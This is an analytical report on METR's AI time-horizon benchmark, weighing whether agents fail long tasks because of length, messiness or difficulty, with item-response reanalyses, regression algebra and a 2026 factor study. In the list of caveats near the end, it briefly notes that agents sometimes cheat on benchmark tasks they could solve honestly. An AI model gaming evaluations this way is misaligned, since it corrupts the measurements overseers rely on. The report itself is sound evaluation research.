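A sceptic can reply that people call a task messy after agents have failed at it. Kwa and colleagues based their remarks about feedback on transcripts they read when they already knew which tasks had gone badly. If "blackbox" had turned out to be easy, someone might have described it as a clean puzzle with a single right answer.

An exchange beneath Greenblatt's post shows how this can happen. A reader pointed out that if his easy-to-verify tasks were chains of steps with a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times the 90% horizon, and Greenblatt was claiming a far larger gap. The reader suggested that some of the tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs new ideas or good taste, and that these tasks perhaps didn't belong in the category. Greenblatt agreed that some tasks have a part that agents find hard, and added that nearly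 every task needs some taste or new thinking. If a task can be removed from the category whenever an agent fails at it, no result could disprove the claim that agents do well on the category.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, raises a related doubt. A task may look unverifiable today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the task itself. If an agent learns to write good tests for a vaguely described program, the task is in effect less messy, even though the instructions are the same.

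The objection is strongest against categories that depend on words such as "taste". It is weaker against features that people can record before an agent attempts the task, such as whether the task comes with tests, whether the instructions set a target, and whether a mistake can be undone. Several of METR's sixteen messiness factors are features like these, and Kwa and colleagues controlled for length and still found that models did worse on tasks with higher messiness scores.

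## The view that length stands in for difficulty

A third view is that agents fail on long tasks because those tasks are hard, and that human time only roughly indicates how hard they are. On this view, extra steps and vague instructions matter to the extent that they make a task harder. METR's notes beneath its running chart of time horizons describe the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. But in its March note, METR called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty to models, and counted this among the biggest sources of uncertainty in its results.

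Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's current suite has five eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved one of them on every attempt, one on half its attempts, two on a quarter each, and one on none.

### Difficulty as examiners measure it

Exam boards face a similar problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the example of 200 students taking a 50-question maths exam. Their percentage scores depend on whether the questions happened to be easy or hard. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the record of who answered what, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard. A question counts as difficult if students tend to get it wrong, allowing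 for how able those students are.

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that Elo ratings in chess use the same arithmetic, with an opponent in place of the question. A fuller version of the model also gives each question a "discrimination", which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Almost everyone can answer "What is 3×2?", so it barely separates students, while a simple proof separates them well.

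METR's success curve has the same form, with an AI in place of the student and a task in place of the question. The AI's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human. METR sets the difficulty from that human time instead of estimating it from the results, so two one-hour tasks have the same difficulty in its curve even if every AI solves one and none solves the other.

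The model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. So if two tasks each take people two hours, one could be as hard for an AI as a typical 25-minute task, and the other as hard as a typical task of more than nine hours.

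A statistician who works with METR replied beneath the post that some of this spread probably comes from the human times, especially those that experts guessed. The statistician had built a similar model that handled the guessed times separately, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, whereas those in the post were several times shorter. Both statistical models allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, so the disagreement is about how much those tasks differ.

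### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian applied item-response theory to METR's results. Their main model has two parts:

log-odds of success = α − β·θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's AI difficulty and β is the slope. Both θ and β are the same for every AI. The function f converts human time, t, into the typical difficulty of tasks of that length. It can rise quickly or slowly as tasks get longer, but it can't fall. The family and task effects allow a task to be harder or easier than is typical for its length. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as several levels of the same puzzle, and METR's 228 tasks form 79 families. All the tasks in a family share the same family effect, while each task has its own task effect.

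The function is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where the relationship is weak. An AI therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat region counts against the view that length itself lowers success. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a ten-minute half-life would complete 81% of three-minute tasks and about 13% of 30-minute ones. Errors in the human times flatten any such relationship, but they are unlikely to explain why it is flat only here, because METR saw no clear sign that baseliners' times are noisier at some lengths than at others. The shorter tasks in this band may happen to be unusually hard for their length, in which case length could still lower success on each task even though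 the average stays flat.

Nguyen and Fithian compared f with the line that would result if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. In the flat region, human time predicts difficulty less well than that. They wrote that where difficulty varies widely but doesn't rise with time, either difficulty is hard to predict or nobody has found the right predictor. Messiness is an obvious candidate for that predictor, but their model doesn't include it.

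To test the models, they split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. Splitting by family meant that no model was fitted to close relatives of the tasks whose results it predicted. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks.

| Model | Difficulty as tasks get longer | Slope | Accuracy on held-out families |
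|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original | Straight line in log time | One per AI | Worse than the shared-slope line on 11 of 12 scores |
| Shared-slope line | Straight line in log time | Same for all AIs | The baseline |
| Shared curve | Flexible curve | Same for all AIs | Better than the baseline on all 12 |
| Curve with family and task effects | Flexible curve, plus variation among tasks | Same for all AIs | Better than the baseline on all 12 |

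Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original margins of error. For most AIs, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The three shared-slope models give nearly the same curve for the strongest AIs, so a straight line predicts how a current system will do almost as well.

METR's March note had already shown the advantage of a shared slope. The more strongly METR pulled each AI's slope towards the average, the better it predicted results on unseen task families. A single number for each AI, its ability, therefore captures most of what is useful for prediction. This fits the difficulty view, in which better AIs are further along one scale, but it doesn't count against the length view, because Ord's and Hilton's models also describe each agent with one number.

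### METR's chart without the human-time conversion

Ability has no natural unit and can be defined without human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's time horizons as closely as possible, then plotted each AI's ability against its release date. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and visibly closer to it than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model were.

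This happens because METR's straight-line model sets the logarithm of the horizon equal to ability divided by slope. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, that quotient is a difficulty, which they convert to minutes using the inverse of f. If they skip the conversion, they get METR's numbers. They concluded that METR may be estimating ability when it means to estimate a time horizon.

A much cruder measure, the share of METR's tasks that an AI completes, gives a similar chart. Lewis found that the logarithm of an AI's horizon rises almost in a straight line with this share, and that each additional six percentage points roughly doubles the horizon. METR gives every AI the same tasks, so the number solved almost determines the ability estimate. *How to game the METR plot* had already suggested that the horizon may add little information to the plain success rate.

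None of this shows that length is irrelevant. Ability and the time horizon would match just as well if human time determined difficulty perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian's main model also uses human times to estimate abilities, and the match depends on f being nearly linear outside the flat region.

In a more informative test, they first estimated abilities and difficulties with a Rasch model, which uses only the record of successes and failures, and then used human times to draw f. This version predicted results nearly as well as their two main models. So one can rank METR's tasks by AI difficulty without knowing how long any of them takes a person, and then use the human times to supply the units. This is consistent with METR's January note, where METR describes the horizon as a way to convert benchmark performance into an intuitive comparison with people.

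### Repeated runs usually agree

METR has each AI attempt a task several times, usually six or eight. If only length and luck decided the results, an agent's runs on tasks near its horizon would resemble coin tosses. The chance that six independent runs at 50% all succeed or all fail is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%

If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of a task, eight runs would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. But GPT-5 had the same result on every run for about two-thirds of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks aren't all exactly at its 50% horizon, but that makes little difference. With a slope of 0.6, its predicted success falls from 59% at the short end of the range to 44% at the long end, and six independent runs would still all agree less than 5% of the time.

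The pattern holds across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were unanimous. If runs were independent and the straight-line model were right about each task, about 60% would be unanimous. Even that figure is high because most AIs are far better or far worse than most tasks require. An AI with a 99% chance of success on a task would succeed on all six runs 94% of the time. GPT-5's results near its horizon are therefore the stronger evidence.

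Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of success on a third of its tasks, 50% on another third and 2% on the rest. Its average success rate is exactly 50%, but if it attempts each task six times, all six attempts will have the same result on about 60% of tasks. METR's curve would predict this agent's average correctly but be far off on two-thirds of the individual tasks.

This shows that something that differs between tasks of the same length, and stays the same from one attempt to the next, determines most of the results. A model that gives each agent a single failure rate for all tasks can't produce this much agreement.

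Making a task longer could still lower an agent's success on it. Suppose two tasks each take people two hours, and an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on the first and 20 minutes on the second. It would succeed 93% of the time on the first and less than 2% of the time on the second, so its six runs on each task would usually all have the same result. If the first task grew to 20 hours of the same kind of work, the agent's success rate would fall to 50%, but repeating the tasks at their original lengths can't reveal this.

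An agent's runs on the same task may agree for reasons other than difficulty. Each run starts from the same instructions, for example, so the agent may misread them the same way every time. An AI's ability and a task's difficulty don't fully describe how that AI does on that task, so Nguyen and Fithian added a term that lets the AI's runs on the task agree more than those two numbers imply.

For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on the RE-Bench problem that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never solved. The success rate also rose from 0% to 83% on one level of "symbolic regression", the hidden-function puzzle that had been among the hardest for its length in METR's 2025 paper. A handful of such gains had a large effect on the time horizon. When METR left out the public tasks, which include all the RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven.

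Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR noted that the RE-Bench problems are mostly about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at, and suspected that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. Either way, the order of difficulty changed between two models from the same company, so giving each task a single difficulty is also an approximation.

### Why harder tasks might take people longer

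Human time could stand in for difficulty if, as Lewis suggests, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. An adult who knows the times tables answers a multiplication question somewhat faster than a child who has to work it out. But the same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics, which a doctoral student could answer far sooner. Lewis cites studies of human response times, from reaction tests to untimed online exams, in which the times are roughly symmetric around their average on a logarithmic scale and a person's ability works as a multiplier.

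If a task's difficulty equals the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a constant, the Rasch model gives METR's curve, in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. An AI would then succeed less often on longer tasks even if length itself had no effect. Hilton's hardest-step model and a suitable mix of half-lives also give this curve, so we can't tell from its shape which explanation is right.

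The assumption also implies that a task's length depends on who the baseliners are, so a two-hour task could become a one-hour or a four-hour task with different ones. If all the baseliners were slower by the same factor, every task would move along the scale together and the success curve would keep its shape.

Length can stand in for difficulty only if the things that slow people down also make AIs fail. METR's January note gives several cases where they don't. In 2025, time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, models' success didn't correlate with a job's price, which should roughly track the hours of work it needs. Kwa wrote that he still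 didn't know why there was no correlation.

In Lewis's account, length may matter too. He suggests that an HCAST task may be like a chain of the single-step exercises METR uses for its shortest tasks, where every step has to succeed. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 50-step chain about 61% of the time, and one at 97% would complete it about 22% of the time. The two AIs would look nearly equal on the short exercises and very different on HCAST, so in item-response theory terms the longer tasks would have higher discrimination.

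This would also explain the odd result in METR's March note that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon. A single curve is fitted to both short tasks, which separate AIs weakly, and long ones, which separate them sharply, so its slope falls between the two. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can follow the steeper decline on the long ones. METR's explanation assumes less, since an occasional failure on a trivial task flattens the curve even if the long tasks aren't chains.

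### Whether difficulty has one scale

Adam Scholl made a more basic objection in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), arguing that a task's difficulty is not in general a function of the time it takes. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine and discovering the laws of electromagnetism would all take a very long time, but for different reasons. Scholl accepted that harder tasks take longer when everything else is equal, but thought this was rarely the case.

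METR's definition of a task excludes the canal example, because many people could dig a canal at once, but it doesn't answer the Shannon and Amundsen examples. METR's better defence is that its claim is narrower, since nearly all its tasks involve software, and the time humans take on those tasks does predict how hard they are for AI. Scholl replies that software work ranges from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that progress on the first may be little evidence of progress on the second.

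Scholl also suspected that benchmarks favour easy problems, because anyone who can write an exact test for a solution already knows what a solution looks like, which usually means the problem is closer to existing knowledge. If so, a benchmark's eight-hour tasks are easier than most eight-hour tasks. He acknowledged exceptions, including famous open problems in mathematics, several of which AI systems have since solved. A task with an exact test can therefore be extremely hard for people, which weakens his argument that testable problems tend to be easier.

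A researcher behind METR's paper replied in the comments that the team had run four further experiments to test whether its results held beyond its own tasks. These included the messiness ratings and a small set of issues from METR's own code. Scholl, who had remembered these checks as narrower, corrected the point but still thought them too limited to support forecasts of world-changing AI. Another commenter compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more computing power and are useful for prediction although nobody can derive them from first principles. The comparison is a fair defence of using the horizon to forecast, but it gives no reason to think that length causes failures.

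Lewis questions whether equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in ability. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, and he thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. In minutes, the increase was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, which he considers absurd, but it was about 1.3 doublings, a modest step. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either. They also saw no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the current suite to follow the straight line.

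METR had conceded part of this before Lewis wrote, when Kwa said in the January note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Lewis could accept METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow and still deny that AI ability is growing exponentially, because he thinks the exponential growth may come from how the time humans need increases with difficulty.

### Predicting a task that no AI has tried

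AI difficulty explains failures in a weaker sense than length or messiness would. Researchers estimate it from the failures themselves, so it is circular to say that an AI failed a task because the task has a high AI difficulty. The estimate is informative when other AIs of similar ability tend to fail the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume this in their model, and they didn't test whether a model with several kinds of difficulty would do better.

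In their test on held-out families, the model has no results from which to estimate the family and task effects. It has to average over all the values they might take, and its only information about a particular task is the human time. Human time is therefore still useful because it is available before any system has tried a task, though AI difficulty may describe the task better after a few dozen have.

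In its March note, METR said it had not yet modeled AI difficulty separately from human time, and gave messiness as one reason the two might differ. People can rate a task's messiness before any AI attempts it, just as they can measure human time. If these ratings explain some of the differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, adding them should improve predictions for new tasks.

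## Attempts to separate length from messiness in the benchmark data

METR had already collected ratings of this kind for the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. Two contractors and one researcher recorded which of 16 messiness factors were present in each of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about 100 in all. They didn't rate the single-step exercises. METR chose factors that it expected to be more common in real work than in its own tasks and to affect how well agents do. The table paraphrases seven of them.

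| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from a real job or represents one from start to finish, and nobody cut it down to a smaller, easier piece |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| No means of checking | The agent has to do a fair amount of work to check its own answer |
| Unclear scoring | Missing information about the scoring leaves real doubt about the best course of action |
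| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit the agent's weak moves |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out something it couldn't have known, for example by probing an unfamiliar system |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property is a significant source of the difficulty |

Every factor counts equally towards a task's messiness score. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

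Some definitions of the messiness factors partly depend on length or difficulty, which accounts for part of the link between messiness and length. A novel situation counts only if it makes the task harder. The real-life factor excludes small pieces of larger jobs, and those pieces are mostly short. The factor for irreversible mistakes covers the first half of the work, and such a mistake is more likely when that half lasts four hours than when it lasts four minutes.

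The link also appears in METR's plot of the scores against human time. Long messy tasks mostly had low success rates and short clean ones had high success rates, as all three views predict. Only the few short messy tasks and long clean ones help distinguish between the views.

### The regression on leftover success

To test whether messiness matters after accounting for length, METR first used each agent's success curve to predict its success rate on each task from the task's length. It then subtracted the prediction from the actual success rate to get the excess success rate. An agent that solves a task in 25% of its attempts, when the curve predicts 40%, has an excess of minus 15 percentage points. Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the excess success rates against the messiness scores.

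On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length predicted (slope = −0.081). Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain (R² = 0.251).

The paper defines excess success, the quantity behind this result, in two ways. The plot's caption defines it as the difference between actual and predicted success, but another appendix divides that difference by the predicted rate. One more factor would lower a task's success rate from a predicted 40% to about 32% under the first definition, or to about 37% under the second. The first is more likely to apply here because the caption describes this regression in particular, so the calculations below assume it.

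The eight-point effect is large: one more messiness factor lowers success nearly as much as doubling the length of the task. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would solve about 97% of one-minute tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks, a fall of 89 points over ten doublings, or about nine points per doubling. But the line can't hold much beyond the suite, because it would put a research paper between 47 and 96 points below a task of the same length with an average messiness score. METR calls the line an approximation, meant to give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

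METR also found that different models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Their success rates on individual tasks correlated at 0.71. Excess success rates, measured relative to the rates predicted from task length, still correlated at 0.38. Something other than length therefore makes certain tasks harder across models, and messiness could be part of it.

METR gave a reason to think the regression exaggerates the effect of messiness. It chose factors partly because they seemed relevant to model performance, expected each one to make tasks harder, and described them as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". Factors chosen this way will correlate with the failures of the models METR had been watching, and METR expected them to work less well for models released long before or after. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the figure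 of eight points applies to models from 2023 to 2025 and may be too high even for them.

### Progress on the cleaner and messier halves

METR also divided the tasks into a cleaner half and a messier half and tracked success rates on each over time. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points on both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. METR found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off.

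This qualifies the finding Witkin wanted METR to headline, that no model solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. His figure covers tasks of every length. If success on messy tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, it must have reached at least 40%, so the long tasks probably pull the overall figure down. Some of the difference may come from o3 and o4-mini, which METR added after the first version of the paper. Still, the difference suggests that length helps predict success even among messy tasks.

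Parallel trends are more useful for forecasting than for identifying causes. If messy tasks were simply harder on a single scale of difficulty, better models would improve on both halves of the tasks, with the messier half some way behind. The same would happen if messiness imposed a fixed penalty and length had no effect. Equal gains in percentage points can also be unequal on the log-odds scale of the success curve. Going from 10% to 50% adds 2.2, while going from 40% to 80% adds 1.8.

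### What the two-step method leaves out

METR's regression tests whether messiness matters for agent success after controlling for length. The two-step method can't determine whether length still matters after controlling for messiness, which is also in dispute.

Let L be task length (on a logarithmic scale) and M the messiness score, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the correlation between them, and suppose that a task's failure score F is

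F = aL + bM + noise

where a is the true effect of length and b the true effect of messiness. The first step fits F to length alone. Tasks that are one unit longer are also r units messier on average, so the fitted slope is

a + br

Length gets the credit for whatever part of the messiness effect travels with it. Subtracting this prediction leaves

F − (a + br)L = b(M − rL) + noise

The second step fits what is left to messiness. The covariance of M − rL with M is 1 − r², so the slope is

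b(1 − r²)

If length has no effect, with a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0.6, the first step still gives length a slope of 0.6. The second gives messiness a slope of 0.64, although its true effect is 1. Someone reading these results would conclude that length and messiness matter about equally. With no noise in the data, length alone would appear to explain 36% of the variation in failure, all of which is due to messiness.

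Reversing the order of the steps changes the result. The table compares both orders for three cases, each with r = 0.6.

| True effects | Slope for length alone | Slope for messiness on what is left | Slope for messiness alone | Slope for length on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messiness only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Length only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
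| Both equally (a = b = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

METR's results correspond to the two slopes that start from length. In this simple setting, when the variation in success that length leaves unexplained is regressed on messiness, the slope is zero only if messiness has no effect. METR's −0.081 is therefore evidence against the pure length view, in which only the amount of work matters. But that slope, b(1 − r²), doesn't contain a, the effect of length, so no value of it could show whether that effect is large, small or zero.

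The invented agent from the beginning of the report, which solves 80% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones whatever their length, shows the same result in percentages. It succeeds on 75% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, so the first step attributes a 35-point drop to length. Relative to those averages, the agent does 11 points better on clean tasks and 14 points worse on messy ones. The second step therefore estimates that messiness lowers success by 25 points, when the true effect is 50. This matches the formula, since the correlation between length and messiness in that table is 0.70, and 1 − 0.70² is about one half.

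### How much of the fall messiness could explain

The formulas can also be solved for a and b, given the slope for length alone, the slope for messiness on what length leaves unexplained, and r. METR published enough to get the two slopes. The paper's text describes messiness as correlated with length but doesn't give the size of the correlation, so the calculation has to try several values of r.

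If the relationships are linear and r is 0.6, the true effect of each messiness factor is a drop of 8.1/(1 − 0.36), or about 12.7 points. For messiness to explain the whole 89-point fall between one-minute and 16-hour tasks, the average messiness score would have to rise by 89/12.7, or about seven factors, over that range.

| Correlation between length and messiness | True cost of one factor | Rise in average score needed to explain the whole fall |
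|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 points | 9.2 factors |
| 0.6 | 12.7 points | 7.0 factors |
| 0.8 | 22.5 points | 4.0 factors |

A rise of nine is impossible because no task scored above 8. A rise of seven isn't credible either. Average scores would have to climb from about zero to about seven, and with a correlation of only 0.6, individual scores would vary so widely around that trend that many would exceed 8. A rise of four is quite possible with an average of 3.2. So if the correlation is around 0.6 or lower, messiness as METR scored it can't explain the whole fall in success, and length or something else that goes with it must explain part of it. If the correlation is 0.8, messiness could explain the whole fall. A correlation above about 0.87 is hard to reconcile with METR's R² of 0.251, because length and leftover success are roughly uncorrelated, so the shares of the variation in messiness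 that they explain can't add up to more than 100%.

This estimate is crude because success isn't linear in length, the agents in METR's data had many different horizons, and the figure of eight points may be inflated for the reason METR gave. If the figure were smaller, messiness would explain less of the fall. But errors in the messiness ratings would understate the effect of messiness and overstate that of length, while errors in human time would do the opposite. Any remaining effect of length wouldn't prove that length itself causes failures, because it could be due to difficulty that the 16 factors don't capture.

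### The regression nobody has published

The direct solution is to estimate the effects of length and messiness together in one model, as in the extended success curve described earlier. Nobody appears to have published this for METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues reported only the two-step version, and the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian used each task's human time and family but no measure of messiness.

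Their formula for a task's AI difficulty, θ, has an obvious place for the messiness score, m, as one more term:

θ = f(log₂ t) + γ·m + family effect + task effect

With γ·m in the model, the function of human time, f, would flatten if only messiness mattered, and γ would be about zero if only length mattered. Nguyen and Fithian recommend something close to this, plotting estimated difficulty against proposed annotations other than human time, but they don't try any.

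Outsiders may not be able to separate length from messiness in this data, because the messiness scores don't seem to be public. The paper defines all 16 factors and plots the scores, but METR promised code and data for only some of its core figures, with code for others on request. Rating the tasks again would require access to them, and METR keeps most of them private so that developers don't train models on them, deliberately or by accident.

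METR may not have run the joint regression itself because it had too little data. Explaining the paper's limits in METR's January note, Thomas Kwa wrote that writing tasks and timing people were both so expensive that the team had done the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result, so the data couldn't support some secondary and subset analyses. He also thought there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, though messiness needs only one if it has the same effect on every agent.

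The main obstacle is that length and messiness are correlated. A joint regression has to estimate their separate effects from the tasks where the two don't move together, and the uncertainty of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At r = 0.6, the margin of error on the effect of length is 25% wider than it would be if length and messiness were unrelated, and at r = 0.8 it is 67% wider. With about a hundred rated tasks, many of them closely related and from the same family, the joint regression might well show only that length accounts for somewhere between none and all of the decline in success. Even a range that wide would be more informative about the effect of length than the two-step version.

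### Twenty-five factors rated by GPT-5.4

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to explain why agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. The researcher tested most of the popular theories, including Greenblatt's claim about easily checked work, and described the outcome as mostly a null result.

The researcher placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools that an agent attempting the task would have. It explored the files and then rated the task on about 25 factors. Nearly all were yes-or-no questions:

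- Can the agent check its exact score, or a good proxy for it, as often as it likes?
- Can it recover cheaply from any mistake?
- Is it unlikely to have to throw away a partly working solution and start on a different approach?
- Is the task close to the kind of work on which developers train models?
- Could a team of experts finish in under a tenth of the time one expert needs?
- Does every subtask take less than 5% of the total time?

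The last two questions bear on length directly, because they ask whether a long task is really a collection of short ones.

As in METR's analysis, the outcome was the gap between an agent's actual success on a task and the success that the agent's curve predicted from the task's length. The researcher averaged this gap over Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. To avoid tailoring the method to the results, the researcher developed the factors and the instructions for GPT-5.4 on a small subset of tasks, and named the three most promising factors before running the full analysis.

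One of those three was a version of Greenblatt's category, tasks that the agent can check and that need no new ideas, but not limited to software engineering. Another covered tasks that an agent can solve by combining known approaches and improving the result step by step, and tasks too routine to need this. The researcher tested each factor in three ways: its correlation with the gap, the difference in the average gap between tasks with and without the factor, and how well it predicted whether agents would do better or worse than expected. The effects were small, one had the wrong sign, and the margins of error were wide.

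A wider set of factors did little better. Testing many factors calls for a stricter significance threshold, since some will look important by chance, but few were significant even without one. Some of those had the opposite effect from what the researcher expected. The only factor with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether the agent could solve the task with approaches it already knew, and that was barely significant on one of the three tests.

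The author didn't conclude that the theories were wrong and offered several explanations for the lack of a signal:

- The differences may be much larger outside METR's suite, which consists of software tasks that a program can score.
- GPT-5.4's ratings may be unreliable. They looked reasonable in a limited number of spot checks, but some of the definitions were vague, and a model that sees only what the agent sees may misjudge how much new thinking a task requires.
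- Yes-or-no answers throw away information about degree.
- METR scores a run as a failure if the agent cheats, and an agent may cheat on a task that it could have solved honestly.
- Some tasks depend on websites that have changed since METR timed people on them, and the human times are imperfect anyway.
- Several factors may matter at once and be correlated with one another in complicated ways.

The author still believes that agents perform unevenly, even within the suite. The author's best guess was that they do well on tasks that resemble their training or let them improve a solution in small steps, and poorly on tasks that require a new approach. This impression comes from reading transcripts and results, and the analysis doesn't support it.

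### Why this null result is weak evidence

The 2026 analysis and METR's differ in nearly every respect, so their results may not conflict, even though one found a sizeable effect of messiness and the other found almost none.

| | METR, 2025 | The 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two contractors and a researcher | GPT-5.4 |
| Factors | 16, added into one score | About 25, tested one at a time or in a few combinations |
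| Agents | Models released from 2023 to 2025 | Four models from late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Outcome | Success compared with the prediction from length | The same |
| Result | About eight points lower success per factor, R² of 0.251 | Small effects, one barely significant |

Newer models may have got better at handling messiness, which would fit METR's warning that its factors would lose predictive power over time. A single factor is also much harder to detect than a score that adds up sixteen. Suppose a suite has 150 tasks, and the gap between actual and predicted success has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If half the tasks have a factor, the margin of error on the difference between tasks with and without it is about ten points either way. If only 15 tasks lack the factor, the margin is about 16 points. An effect of eight points, the size METR found for an average messiness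 factor, would usually fail to reach significance in either case. The true margins are wider because tasks from the same family tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks.

Nearly all the tasks in this suite are tidy by the standards of ordinary work, so questions about feedback or recovery must often split them unevenly, with most tasks getting the same answer. None of the tasks has the features people usually mean by messy work, such as a client who isn't sure what they want. Comparing tasks that score 2 with tasks that score 5 on METR's messiness scale gives little evidence about tasks that would score 12.

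The 2026 analysis also used a two-step method, which weakens the test further. It first attributed as much of the variation in results as possible to length, so a factor common in long tasks lost part of its effect before it was tested. If the correlation between the factor and length were 0.6, the factor would lose 36% of its effect, and the remainder would be harder to distinguish from zero.

For the same reason, the null result doesn't favour length over messiness. The analysis started from the curve based on human time, so it didn't test length itself. It found that, among fairly clean software tasks of a given length, none of these simple features reliably identifies the ones that recent agents fail.

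## What the measured human time already contains

Both analyses looked for the effect of messiness only in the variation in agent success that human time left unexplained. But messiness slows people down too, so human time already includes part of that effect.

### Two tasks with the same amount of typing

Suppose two jobs need the same script, which takes 30 minutes to type. The first brief names the input file, lists the output columns and includes a test. The second brief is just "Tidy up the customer data for the sales team." Someone given the second brief spends 90 minutes opening files and guessing what the sales team needs before typing the script, so the first job is measured at 30 minutes and the second at two hours.

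METR's curve predicts that an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 will succeed 65% of the time on the first job and 35% on the second. Suppose those rates are right, and the agent does worse on the second job because it often misreads the vague brief. Length then predicts both results exactly, leaving no variation for messiness to explain. A regression on the residuals would therefore find no effect of messiness, although the brief is the only difference between the jobs.

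In symbols, let w be the time a job would take a person with a clear brief, and let each point of messiness, m, add d doublings to that time. The measured time is then t = w·2^(dm). If the agent's success depends on the work and the mess separately,

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(w) − c·m

then writing the same thing in terms of measured time gives

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t) − (c − bd)·m

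So even the joint regression, which nobody has published, would estimate c − bd, which is smaller than the true harm from messiness, c. In the example, b is 0.6, d is 2 and c is 1.2, so the estimate is zero. If messiness slowed people a lot and hurt agents only a little, the regression would make messiness appear to help agents.

Controlling for messiness removes part of what task length measures, because among tasks with equal messiness scores, human time no longer varies with the mess that the score records. If success then fell less steeply with task length, human time would still be a good predictor without the adjustment, but some of its predictive power would have come from the mess.

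In METR's experiment with scrambled file names, people took more than twice as long to find the same fact, but o1 did better. Measured human time includes the delay that mess causes people, but that delay can be a poor guide to how much the mess lowers an agent's success rate.

### How METR times people

Human baseliners work in the same software environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. For the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They estimated task length with the geometric mean of the completion times because those times are roughly log-normal, with a few very slow ones, and because it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average. The ordinary average would make the estimates about 25% longer,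 according to METR's January note.

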